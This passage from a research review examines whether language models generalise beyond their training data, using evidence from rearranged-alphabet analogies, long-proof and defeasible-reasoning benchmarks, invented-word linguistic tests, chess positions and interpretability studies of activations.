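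The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it is unknown whether the swings persist in current models. A near-ceiling score would limit the size of the swings. A model that averages 98% over four equally common versions must score at least 92% on the worst one. But if a test mixes a hundred equally common versions, a model could average 98% and still get every question wrong in two of them.

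### The rearranged alphabet

The longest argument about changed content concerns letter puzzles. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what does "i j k l" become? The usual answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on several kinds of analogy, including puzzles like this one.

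Two pairs of critics, Hodel and West and then Lewis and Mitchell, replied that such puzzles may resemble text on the internet. They rearranged the alphabet and gave the new order in the prompt. One such alphabet begins:

> x y l k w b f z t n j r q …

With the alphabet reordered, "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", so "f z t n" should become "f z t j". The rule is the same as before, but knowing the usual order of the letters no longer helps. Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than with the ordinary alphabet, while people stayed about as accurate. They also used strings of non-letter symbols, and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that people did better than every model in their study.

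The comparison with people is the critics' most important control. If the new alphabet had just made the puzzles harder, people should have lost accuracy too. They mostly didn't, so the drop in the models' accuracy reflects something about them, but it doesn't show which step went wrong.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) argues that the difficult step was counting. To find the letter after "n" in a new alphabet, a solver has to locate "n" in the list, and language models of the time were bad at tracking positions. If so, GPT-4 might understand the analogy and still give the wrong letter.

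This was tested by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, GPT-4 used code only to look up the positions of letters, and its accuracy rose from significantly below that of the human participants to about their level. People also found some of these puzzles hard, averaging only 51.5% when the rule moved letters two places instead of one.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule in a rearranged alphabet. It is weaker evidence that counting was the whole problem, because the version with code also usually wrote out its reasoning, while the prompt without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer. Writing out the reasoning may account for some of the improvement. The version with code was also tested on only 120 puzzles, compared with 600 for the version without it.

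Webb and colleagues conclude that the failure wasn't a general inability to solve analogies, and their result supports this. But GPT-4 needed no code to find the letter after "l" in the ordinary alphabet, whose order it knew from training, so the critics were right that its accuracy depended on familiar content. The reply shows that at least part of this dependence came from looking up letters rather than finding the rule.

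*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on the same kinds of puzzle, with 600 puzzles for each step size. The figures are the percentages of puzzles answered correctly.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
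| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

They didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so the table doesn't show the gap between each model's scores on the two alphabets. But no model can score above 100% on the ordinary version, which limits how large the gap can be. GPT-5.4 can lose at most 0.8 points from the new alphabet with steps of one and 2.7 with steps of two, so its gap on these puzzles has practically closed. GLM-5.3's gap could be anywhere up to 41 points with steps of one and about 70 with steps of two.

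Long and colleagues used a single rearranged alphabet from Webb and colleagues' test, and the puzzles had been public for years, so GPT-5.4 may have been trained on that alphabet. A newly shuffled alphabet would test this with little effort. However, the six kinds of change in the test, such as moving the last letter forward or sorting the string, would still be the same ones that the original puzzles used with the ordinary alphabet.

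## Does success hold when proofs get longer or the rules change?

Like the puzzles with a rearranged alphabet, PrOntoQA changes the names but keeps familiar rules, and its proofs are short. Several recent tests also use invented names but change the proof length, the kind of inference or the rules of the world, and models mostly do much worse on them.

### Sixty-four hops without writing anything down

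*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* uses an expanded PrOntoQA with 624 category names. The dataset has eight proof lengths between 1 and 64 hops, with 500 true-or-false items at each length. The paper replaces the generator's random ontology with a single chain of exactly the desired length but keeps the original code for sentences and distractors, so the proofs get longer while each hop stays the same.

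They tested one small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, and had it answer immediately. It scored 53.1% across the eight lengths, where guessing gives 50%.

That result concerns a model that can't write out any steps, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If it has to answer at once, it must get through the whole chain in a single pass. Writing "Alex is a tumpus" lets the next pass start from there, which turns a 64-hop proof into 64 easy steps.

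The study's main question was whether training can extend how far a model reasons in one pass. The training puzzles used made-up attributes such as "ugphi" and "nwazao". Two chains of rules started from the same fact, only one of them led to the goal, and the model had to name the correct next step. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a solver must search ahead to find the right branch. Lookahead differs from proof length, because an unbranched chain involves no choices and so has a lookahead of one however long the proof is.

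Qwen3-0.6B, an even smaller model, reached 98% accuracy on puzzles with a lookahead of up to 256 when the researchers raised the lookahead gradually during training. It reached only about 45% when they trained it on the full range from the start.

Qwen3-1.7B, trained in the same gradual way up to a lookahead of 48, scored 57.1% on the long PrOntoQA items, compared with 52.0% for a version trained without the gradual increase. The difference is statistically significant but small. A model that got every one-hop item right and guessed on all the others would score about 56%.

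So training on long chains of invented attributes hardly helped with long chains of invented categories. But the tasks differ in format as well as wording, since one asks for the next step and the other for a final verdict. The gradual training also beat the alternative on 11 of 14 reasoning tests, so some of the skill carried over.

### Twenty-two steps in 62,000 tokens

Models that write out their steps also have trouble with long proofs. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, ICML 2026) tested eight reasoning models from five leading families. Its benchmark, ProloNg, consists of deduction problems in Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a set of facts and rules. As the proofs got deeper, every model eventually did no better than chance, and most failed beyond a depth of 10. The hardest problems had a depth of 22 and were 62,000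 tokens long, about the length of a short novel.

The problems fitted easily within the leading models' limit of up to a million tokens, but text length could still have affected the results. A bare chain of 22 short rules takes only a few hundred tokens, so most of the 62,000 tokens were probably side branches, rules that lead nowhere, or other extra material. A model could fail because the proof is deep, or because it can't find the rule it needs among thousands of others. Testing a two-step proof in 62,000 tokens of text and a 22-step proof in a thousand would help separate these explanations.

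In DERELAB, a test by Sadhu and colleagues, each turn adds a fact about invented categories. The test allows a partial separation. The table shows a short example in its style.

| New information | Is a kitylu made of titanium? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A kitylu is a kind of atool. An atool is a kind of tool. Tools are made of titanium. | Yes | Kitylus inherit the property |
| A deraw is another kind of tool. Deraws are not made of titanium. | Yes | Kitylus aren't deraws |
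| Atools are not made of titanium. | No | The narrower category overrides the wider one |
| Kitylus are made of titanium. | Yes | A fact about kitylus themselves overrides both |

The smaller family trees in DERELAB have roughly four to nine categories, and the larger ones have 20 to 60. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 answered correctly 96.6% of the time on the smaller trees and 80.3% on the larger ones. On single chains, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 70.5%. The harder problems have both more levels and more text, so these drops don't isolate the effect of depth.

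But Sadhu and colleagues also recorded how many hops separated each relevant new fact from the question, and how much probability the model assigned to the right answer. After controlling for differences between conversations, they found that each additional hop lowered that probability by about six percentage points for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. This is evidence that depth itself has an effect, because near and distant facts occur in the same conversations.

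GPT-5.1 showed no such decline, and on the larger trees the probability it assigned to the right answer rose slightly with distance. Its lower accuracy on those trees must have some other cause, perhaps the number of categories it had to keep apart. When the new fact was irrelevant, GPT-5.1 was right 95.9% of the time on small trees and 79.4% on large ones, but it switched to a wrong answer on only about 1% of those turns. Most of its errors on those turns were therefore repeats of earlier mistakes.

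Written reasoning seems to remove most of this loss. Qwen3-32B's accuracy after irrelevant facts fell from 89.3% on small trees to 68.3% on large ones with its reasoning mode off, but only from 99.8% to 93.9% with it on. The comparison is rough because some of the reasoning-mode runs seem to be missing. The distance analysis for the larger trees includes only about half as many turns for that mode as for the other models. The deepest trees also have at most eight levels, far fewer than ProloNg's 22 steps, so these results don't explain ProloNg's.

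### Conclusions that a later fact overturns

The kitylu example differs from PrOntoQA in its logic as well as its size. In ordinary deduction, a new premise never cancels a conclusion that already follows. If φ follows from a set of premises Γ, it still follows when somebody adds another premise ψ:

> If Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ, ψ ⊢ φ

Once a solver has proved that Max isn't hot, no further fact can change the answer. DERELAB tests defeasible reasoning, in which later facts can overturn a conclusion. In its example, the fact about atools reverses the answer, and the fact about kitylus reverses it again.

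GPT-5.1 kept answering "yes" after the facts had overturned that answer much more often with rules of thumb, such as "tools are generally made of titanium", than with inheritance in family trees. Its accuracy was 94 points lower on overturning facts than on supporting ones for rules of thumb, and 25 points lower for inheritance. Although both kinds of problem use invented names and require the model to give up a conclusion, success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other.

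The order of the questions also mattered. After each new fact about a rule of thumb, Sadhu and colleagues asked whether the conclusion still held, and then whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 97.0% of the facts that weakened a conclusion it had just accepted. When they swapped the two questions, its accuracy fell to 26.4%. The logic was the same either way, so the higher score can't measure only whether the model understood how the new fact affected the conclusion.

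### The simplest explanation

Deduction goes from rules to their consequences. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests the reverse, requiring models to infer missing rules from observations. For example, suppose rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist of no particular kind. All three are rainy, and the model must infer what would explain this.

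The best answer is that dalpists are rainy. Saying that rompuses, sarpers and Jerry are each rainy also explains every observation, but it needs three assumptions instead of one. Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, the simpler explanation is better.

Sun and Saparov therefore mark each answer in two ways. Weak accuracy requires only that the hypotheses explain all the observations, while strong accuracy requires exactly the simplest set. They also give each valid answer a quality score:

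> quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer

A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in the proof of an observation. "Dalpists are rainy" appears in three proofs, so the simplest answer averages three uses per hypothesis. Each of the three piecemeal hypotheses appears in one proof, so that answer averages one use and has a quality of 1/3.

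With one missing rule and a single-level family tree, all the models scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Scores generally fell as the trees grew. With several missing rules, every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80% to below 50% when the tree went from one level to two, although the average number of missing rules rose only from 3.0 to 3.5.

A later version of the paper includes GPT-5.4, which, like o3, did consistently better than the older Llama 3 70B. Weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on small trees, but strong accuracy was notably lower and fell faster as the trees grew. Models could often find an explanation but missed the simplest one. Sometimes they just restated an observation, such as giving "Shirley is a borpin" as the explanation for why Shirley is a borpin. They also reversed rules, proposing that rompuses are dalpists when the evidence showed that dalpists are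 rompuses.

One might object that nobody told the models to be brief. The paper's example prompt, "Please produce hypotheses to explain all observations", doesn't mention simplicity, so a model that gives three valid hypotheses has followed it.

The experiments with worked examples partly answer this objection. Eight examples with the simplest answers improved strong accuracy on trees of three and four levels, but only when the examples' trees were as tall as the test's. Examples with one-level trees and a single missing rule also had simple answers but made no significant difference, so showing a model that simple answers were wanted apparently wasn't enough.

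Finetuning also helped less on deeper trees. After Sun and Saparov finetuned the small model Qwen3-4B on problems from their generator, its strong accuracy rose by 11 points on one-level trees but by only 1.5 points on four-level trees.

Height is again confounded with size. In the problems with several missing rules, the average problem grows from 9 statements and 3 missing rules at one level to about 47 statements and 6.6 missing rules at four. The model has to find all the missing rules to count as strongly accurate, so we should expect some decline even if each rule is no harder to find.

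Sun and Saparov describe their data as an out-of-distribution evaluation. The invented categories fit that description, and some of the larger problems probably do too, but the small problems, on which models do well, require ordinary generalisation from a few cases.

### Rulebooks that nobody has read before

CL-bench, a benchmark from 2026, tests whether a model can learn new rules from a document. Each of its 1,899 tasks gives the model a long text of facts, rules or procedures to apply. A hypothetical task would provide the tax code of an invented country and ask what a particular citizen owes. Another model marks the answer against a checklist, and the answer passes only if it meets every requirement.

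In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did a rough, unofficial audit of where the benchmark's 500 texts came from. They counted 313 as public documents, including 36 that the benchmark's makers had modified, and 184 as fictional. They grouped the remaining three, whose origin was unclear, with the fictional texts.

The researchers wanted to train a model to use existing public documents, without paying people to write new ones. Models have already read most of the good ones and may answer questions about them from memory, so the researchers had a model change the names and numbers and shuffle the lists in 3,515 documents, including court opinions, technical standards and company filings. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, but scored nearly zero once the standard had been rewritten.

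For each rewritten document, a model generated questions with checklists. A large model, Qwen3.8-2.4T, then answered every question twice, with and without the document. Wu and colleagues kept a question only if the answer met at least 60% of the checklist with the document and at most 30% without it, and the two scores differed by at least 40 percentage points. This gave them 9,625 examples. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to imitate the large model's answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for meeting more of the checklist. The table shows the percentage of CL-bench tasks the smaller model passed.

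| Origin of the text | Tasks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | 836 | 9.0 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| Fictional or unclear | 1,063 | 17.5 | 31.1 | 32.9 |

The model was trained on altered real documents, yet it improved by 15.4 points on fictional texts and by only 5.1 on public ones. More knowledge of real subjects can't easily explain that difference. The model seems to have become better at using the information in a text, and this carried over to texts about invented worlds.

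Wu and colleagues suggest that their method improves this ability "beyond the training distribution". That is a fair description of the fictional texts' subject matter but not of the task's form, which was very close to what the model had practised. They chose documents to cover 16 of CL-bench's 18 categories, wrote checklists like the benchmark's, and copied its marking prompt word for word for the reinforcement learning.

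The larger gain on fictional texts should also be interpreted carefully because the tasks on public documents may be harder, as Wu and colleagues point out. The scores before training are consistent with this. The difference in gains is smaller in relative terms, with accuracy rising by 88% on fictional texts and 57% on public ones.

Tests outside the task family suggest that the imitation stage taught something general. With imitation, the score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples, rose from 47.4% to 63.8%. It then fell to 51.8% after reinforcement learning, while the overall CL-bench score rose from 22.8% to 24.6%. Spiesberger and colleagues' test for a shallow gain would flag this second stage, although scores on difficult science and mathematics questions continued to rise.

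Much larger models do only slightly better. In September 2026, Tencent's Hy4-preview had the best score in the comparison, 27.6%, and Kimi-K3 scored 27.0%. The comparison doesn't include the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best current score may be higher. An answer that misses one requirement counts as a complete failure, so these models may apply most of a document's rules correctly. Even so, 27.6% is far below the ceiling that cheap models reach on PrOntoQA.

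### Rules that nobody states

CL-bench gives the model its rules in writing. Speakers also follow unstated rules and extend them to new words, as the children did with "wugs". In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested whether models extend two such rules, coercion and preemption. They report in the subtitle that "Models Coerce, but do not Preempt".

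Coercion happens when a listener reinterprets a word to fit its sentence. Nobody can drink a bottle, so a listener who hears "I drank the bottle" takes "the bottle" to mean its contents. Preemption happens when people avoid a phrase that would make sense because speakers regularly use a different one instead. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but rarely "the asleep cat", although the two adjectives mean much the same. They have heard "the cat is asleep" so often, and "the asleep cat" so rarely, that they conclude people don't say the latter.

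Bonial and colleagues tested coercion with invented words. They first used a few sentences to establish that a glempkit is a container, for example by having someone rinse it and put the cork back in, and that a tropmir is a substance. The model then had to choose the more natural ending, "he sipped the glempkit" or "he chipped the tropmir". Two human annotators preferred the container ending, in which the glempkit stands for its contents, in 94% of cases. Qwen3-32B did so in 85% and GPT-5.4 in 75%. The other five models scored between 49% and 65% on the 60 pairs, and most of those scores don't differ reliably from guessing. The claim that models coerce therefore holds only for the two best models in this test.

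To test preemption, they invented adjectives that resemble "asleep", such as "asneld", and others with an ordinary form, such as "blelming". The table shows how often each adjective went before the noun ("the asneld cat") instead of after it ("the cat that was asneld"). The human figures come from a 2011 experiment by Boyd and Goldberg.

| | Real, like "asleep" | Real, ordinary | Invented, like "asleep" | Invented, ordinary |
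|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |

With real words, all three models avoided "the asleep cat" to some extent, and GPT-5.4 did so more strongly than people. With invented words, people still showed a 26-point gap, but the models' gaps nearly vanished or reversed.

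When Bonial and colleagues asked directly, the models sorted the invented adjectives into the right classes nearly 100% of the time. GPT-5.4 could therefore recognise that "asneld" belongs with "asleep" without applying the restriction that goes with that class. Similarly, in DERELAB, GPT-5-mini kept a conclusion and then correctly labelled the new fact as weakening it.

The result mostly holds up. Each percentage for the models is based on only 40 items, so GPT-5.4's reversed gap of 10 points comes from four items and isn't evidence that it prefers "the asneld cat". That result is still hard to reconcile with a gap as large as people's in the opposite direction. The comparison with people is also indirect, because people produced their own sentences while the models chose between two. And the models were never told the restriction, so a model that fails here might still follow a stated rule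 about asneld cats.

A third experiment makes the contrast less sharp. English speakers say "she sold her sister the car" but not "she transported her sister the car". Bonial and colleagues invented verbs of both kinds and used earlier sentences to show that "blesping" is like selling and "brulming" like transporting. GPT-5.4 chose "Sarah blesped her sister the document" over the version with "to her sister" in 32.5% of cases, and the same pattern with "brulmed" in 20%. With real verbs the figures were 37.5% and 15%, so the difference was roughly half as large with invented verbs. Bonial and colleagues don't count this as preemption, because the meaning of a verb like "transport" may explain why it doesn't fit the pattern. If so, a model may extend a restriction to a new word more easily when the restriction follows from meaning than when speakers learn it only from what they never hear.

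## What is found when the training data are known, or when researchers look inside the model?

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for soft contamination, but few companies publish training data that outsiders can search this way. Other researchers train small models on text they have written themselves, so they know exactly what is new to the model, or choose a subject where they can use public records to estimate what is common.

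### Two operations on letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models on nothing but short strings of letters and two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end. Each training example includes the intermediate step:

> APPL, rotate, shift → NCCY, shift → CCYN

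The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often the whole written solution was right. The last column follows from how the researchers built the data.

| Training questions | Test questions | Correct | Do the training data settle the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% | Yes |
| Every pair except rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 0.01% | Yes |
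| Rotate, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% | No, "shift" never occurred |
| Rotate, rotate | Shift, shift | 0% | No, "shift" never occurred |
| Letters A to M | Letters N to Z | 0% | For shifting, but not always for rotating |
| Strings of four letters | Strings of two, three, five or six | 0% | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Some of the zero scores they report don't support this conclusion, because a model trained only on "rotate" has no way to learn what "shift" means.

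The new combination is a fairer test, since the model has practised both operations. It got the first step right every time and the final answer almost always wrong. For example, a model trained only on "rotate, shift" was asked to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then shifted the letters instead of rotating them again. Even in training data with every pair except "rotate, rotate", shifting always followed a first step of rotating. The rule "after rotating, shift" therefore fits the data as well as "do what the instruction says", and the model learned the wrong one.

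The same applies to length. A model that had only seen four-letter strings gave four-letter answers to five-letter questions. It did better on other lengths when its training text included a range of lengths. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a model trained on problems of one to four steps also solved longer ones, in a test with problems of up to eleven steps. The training method differed too, so variety in the data may not fully explain the better result.

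Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem, which in simplified form is:

> test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible error on one item, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. If no test item can occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The theorem is then compatible with both perfect generalisation and complete failure. Δ also compares whole items, so it would be 1 for a test about wumpuses if the word were new, even if the training data contained a million examples of the same form of reasoning.

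The model had failed on operations it had not seen in training, but it quickly learned them when they made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch rather than true generalisation. If anything similar holds for large models, a form that is very rare in a company's training data could still be familiar enough for the model to handle.

To check that their results apply to larger models, Zhao and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the same tasks. On the new combination, Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored zero on single-step problems. But the finetuning ran for 24,000 rounds of 128 examples, about three million in all, and a model that can no longer do one step after so much practice with two has become very specialised. The results are therefore good evidence about the effects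 of narrow training, but weak evidence about models trained on a large part of the web.

Another reason for caution is that a small model's success or failure on a task doesn't show how a large one will do. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared small models trained from scratch with large pretrained ones on the same tasks. The small models learned to tell which of two symbols was more common in a long string, while the large ones, when answering directly, got worse as the string grew. The large models could check whether a link appeared in a list of links, but the small ones failed to learn this in the standard set-up. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size tested.

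### What shape is a zull?

Children who learn the names of balls and blocks also learn that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. Psychologists call such a generalisation about generalisations an overhypothesis. It lets a child who learns the name of one new object apply that name to other objects of the same shape.

Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether language models can learn this from text alone. The models had 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters and were trained on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". "Mundi" is a shape word that applies to every blicket, while the colour and texture words vary. The 1,040 test items covered both nouns from the training text and new nouns. For each item, Cacioli compared the probabilities the model assigned to a right and a wrong word.

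The models chose the right shape for trained nouns 100% of the time, but only 50% to 52% of the time for new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Cacioli concludes that they had memorised examples without learning the general pattern.

The main test can't establish this because it included no example of the new thing. A child who had learned the overhypothesis perfectly would also have to guess, since knowing that all zulls have the same shape doesn't reveal what that shape is.

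A smaller follow-up test did give the model an example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing". The right shape word then rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28 among the model's predictions. But it rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the example had made the shape word more likely in general without connecting it to zulls.

This is better evidence of a failure to generalise, but part of the cause is specific to these models. A model represents each token as a list of numbers that training adjusts. The new nouns never appeared in training, so their numbers were still unadjusted, and the model processed all of them in nearly the same way. The difference returned when Cacioli gave the new nouns the numbers of trained nouns. A large commercial model shouldn't have this problem, because it builds "wumpus" from fragments that appear many times in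 its training data.

Another of Cacioli's experiments is more relevant to large models. Some of the invented things had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape, and the sentences about them followed a recognisable pattern. The models chose the right texture 98% to 100% of the time when the question included that pattern, but 14% to 24% of the time when given only the noun. Their nearly perfect score therefore depended on the wording around the noun. The name-replacement check on PrOntoQA would miss such a dependence because it left the sentence patterns unchanged.

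### Chess positions that nobody has played

Researchers can control the training data of small models, but the disputed conclusion is about large ones. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested commercial models without seeing their training data. They assumed that positions which occur often in recorded games also occur often in training text, and made three sets of 500 positions. Each model had to name the best move. The table shows how often two of the newer models proposed an illegal move.

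| Positions | How the researchers obtained them | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | At least 1,000 occurrences in a database of master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Less familiar | Ten random legal moves by each side, with no match in the database | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Very unfamiliar | Both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares | 51.6% | 72.0% |

Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Some of Claude's errors were answers in invalid notation, which count as illegal moves, but the overall pattern was the same in a second notation.

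Pleiss and colleagues also used a chess program to measure how much each move worsened the player's position. On the very unfamiliar positions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did no better than random legal play, even when the researchers counted only the models' legal moves.

Random chess positions have unusual combinations of pieces, so good moves may be harder to find in them regardless of familiarity. Even Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program, lost between 4 and 54 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move, depending on the set of positions.

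The researchers consider illegal moves stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. That's a good argument, but the rules may be harder to follow in some positions than in others. Random placement can leave the player in check, for example, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. The illegal moves therefore suggest that these models don't apply the rules reliably in strange positions, but they don't show how much of the problem comes from strangeness alone.

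With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss on very unfamiliar positions fell by 65%, to 299 centipawns, counting an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Pleiss and colleagues stress that this loss rose from about 16 times the loss on familiar positions to about 25 times. The ratio rose because the loss on familiar positions fell by an even larger percentage. The difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 to 287 centipawns.

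GPT-5 was the only model the study tested with more reasoning, so the results are strongest for models that answer quickly. Today's best models are also newer than any the study covers.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained their own 270-million-parameter chess model, so they knew what was in its training data. The model consistently chose legal moves in positions very different from those it was trained on. In a variant of chess with randomised starting positions, it played worse than programs that search ahead. A model of the same general type as GPT-5 can therefore learn rules that hold in unfamiliar positions, at least when it is trained only on chess.

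### Reading and replacing activations

Two models can give the same answers, and so get the same score, by different methods. Researchers can sometimes tell the methods apart by examining the models' activations, which are the numbers each layer computes for each token as a model processes a text.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether Max is a wumpus. If it succeeds on new cases, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. In Cacioli's models, a probe identified with 99.2% accuracy the shape that went with a trained noun. Yet for four of the five random seeds used in training, the right shape was never the model's most likely next word.

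Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects the answer. Take two prompts that differ in one word:

> Wumpuses are blue. Zumpuses are red. Max is a wumpus. Max is …
>
> Wumpuses are blue. Zumpuses are red. Max is a zumpus. Max is …

A model is given two prompts about Max and should continue the first with "blue" and the second with "red". Researchers save an activation from the first run and insert it at the same place in the second. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", that activation carries information about Max that the model uses. Repeating this throughout the model shows where the information travels.

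In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) used both methods on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, as it solved fictional PrOntoQA problems. They divided each written solution into ten small tasks of three kinds: choosing what to write next, copying a statement, and drawing a conclusion.

They focused on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Many heads contributed to all three kinds of task, although the researchers had expected each kind to use its own set. The heads that mattered most for drawing conclusions were also enough for the other tasks. Llama 2 7B kept more than 90% of its original accuracy with only about 400 of its 1,024 heads active.

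The model's 32 layers fell roughly into two halves with different functions. In the first half, attention heads moved information between related names, for example from "lempus" to "tumpus" if lempuses were tumpuses. A probe was most accurate around layers 10 to 15 at detecting whether the premises linked two names, denied a link or didn't mention one. The heads that wrote the answer appeared only from about layer 16 onwards.

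Several of these heads produced the same answer, but some took it from the question, some from the steps the model had already written, and some from the solved examples earlier in the prompt, where the same invented name appeared in a different role. Copying a name from those examples can give the right word, but it isn't a valid inference. This model's correct answers therefore seem to come partly from following the premises and partly from copying from the solved examples.

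### Do real and invented names use the same computation?

Dutta and colleagues analysed only solutions about invented categories, so their results can't show whether Llama 2 would handle cats and mammals in the same way. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, compared real and invented names directly, using people instead of animals. They asked four small open models two-step questions, such as what the telephone calling code is for the country where a celebrity was born. The models had to answer without first writing down the country.

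In the middle layers, the activations nevertheless favoured certain countries. Shalev and colleagues fitted a linear formula that used the strength of each country in those layers to predict the strength of each possible answer in the last layer. They then applied the formula, without refitting it, to questions about 100 people who don't exist.

A model has no information about where an invented person was born, but it may still give some countries a higher probability. If it then uses the same second step as for real people, those countries' calling codes should become more likely too. The formula still worked for invented people, but less well. For calling codes in Llama 2 13B, it explained 61% of the variation in the answers, compared with 86% for real people. Across all question types, the average for invented people was above 30%.

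Shalev and colleagues found evidence that part of the second step is the same for real and invented people. They conclude more broadly that the reasoning is independent of the model's training data, but the second step still depends on that data because the model has to know each country's calling code. Their evidence is also only correlational, since they didn't change the activations to see whether the answers changed.

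Activation patching could provide a stronger test of reasoning about fictional creatures. Researchers could insert an activation from a problem about Max the cat into a matching problem about Max the wumpus. If the inserted activation consistently led the model to the right conclusion, the model would probably be using the same computation for both. A high score on wumpuses would then be less likely to depend on a special routine for PrOntoQA's vocabulary, and researchers would have more reason to expect the model to succeed with other invented names.

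Such a result would not show how the model acquired the computation. Suppose one model learned to follow chains of categories from 50 varied examples and another from 50 million similar ones. Both could end up with heads that do the same job, and patching would then give the same result for each, because activations show what a model computes now, not how many examples it learned from.

### Watching a category form

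Researchers have to follow a model's training to learn how a computation develops. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) took partly trained versions of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They continued the ordinary training but mixed in sentences about eight invented things with invented properties.

The things formed a family tree with three levels, but the text never mentioned the categories. They showed only in which things had properties in common. In the paper's simplified example, a bisder and a ruper belong together. The model reads that a bisder "chubbles bragely" but never that a ruper does. The researchers then measured whether it expected this of the ruper anyway:

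> induction advantage = log p(the bisder's property, for a ruper) − average log p(properties of things from other categories, for a ruper)

The models extended a property more readily within a category than across categories. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. In OLMo 2 1B, grouping the things by the similarity of their activations recovered the whole family tree after the training, but not before.

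This is clear evidence of generalisation to a new fact, because the researchers knew the fact was absent from the training data. Unlike Cacioli's zull, the ruper appears in training with other properties, so the model has some basis for guessing that a ruper chubbles bragely. Nothing guarantees that this guess is correct, whereas the answer to a wumpus puzzle follows from its premises.

The model had also been trained extensively on this kind of sentence. The invented facts appeared in all 5,000 training batches, so each was repeated thousands of times.

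With the same data, larger models showed a smaller advantage. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise individual facts faster and so have less need to group them. The larger Pythia models did memorise faster, which fits this explanation. The trend may not hold for today's largest models, which are far bigger and train on much more data.

More ordinary training beforehand generally had the opposite effect, and models that started from later checkpoints extended properties more strongly along the tree. Ordinary text is full of real categories, so the models may have learned from text about robins, sparrows and the like that things alike in some ways tend to be alike in others. They may instead have become better at processing language. To test which explanation is right, researchers could remove much of the text about real categories, train the model again from the start,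 and teach it about bisders and rupers as before.

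## How much evidence is a near-ceiling score, in numbers?

Only people who can train a model from scratch can run an experiment like that. Everyone else has to decide how strongly a score, such as 98 out of 100, supports the claim that a model reasons beyond its training data. The four calculations below illustrate how to do this. Their inputs are made up unless a source is named.

### Ninety-eight out of a hundred

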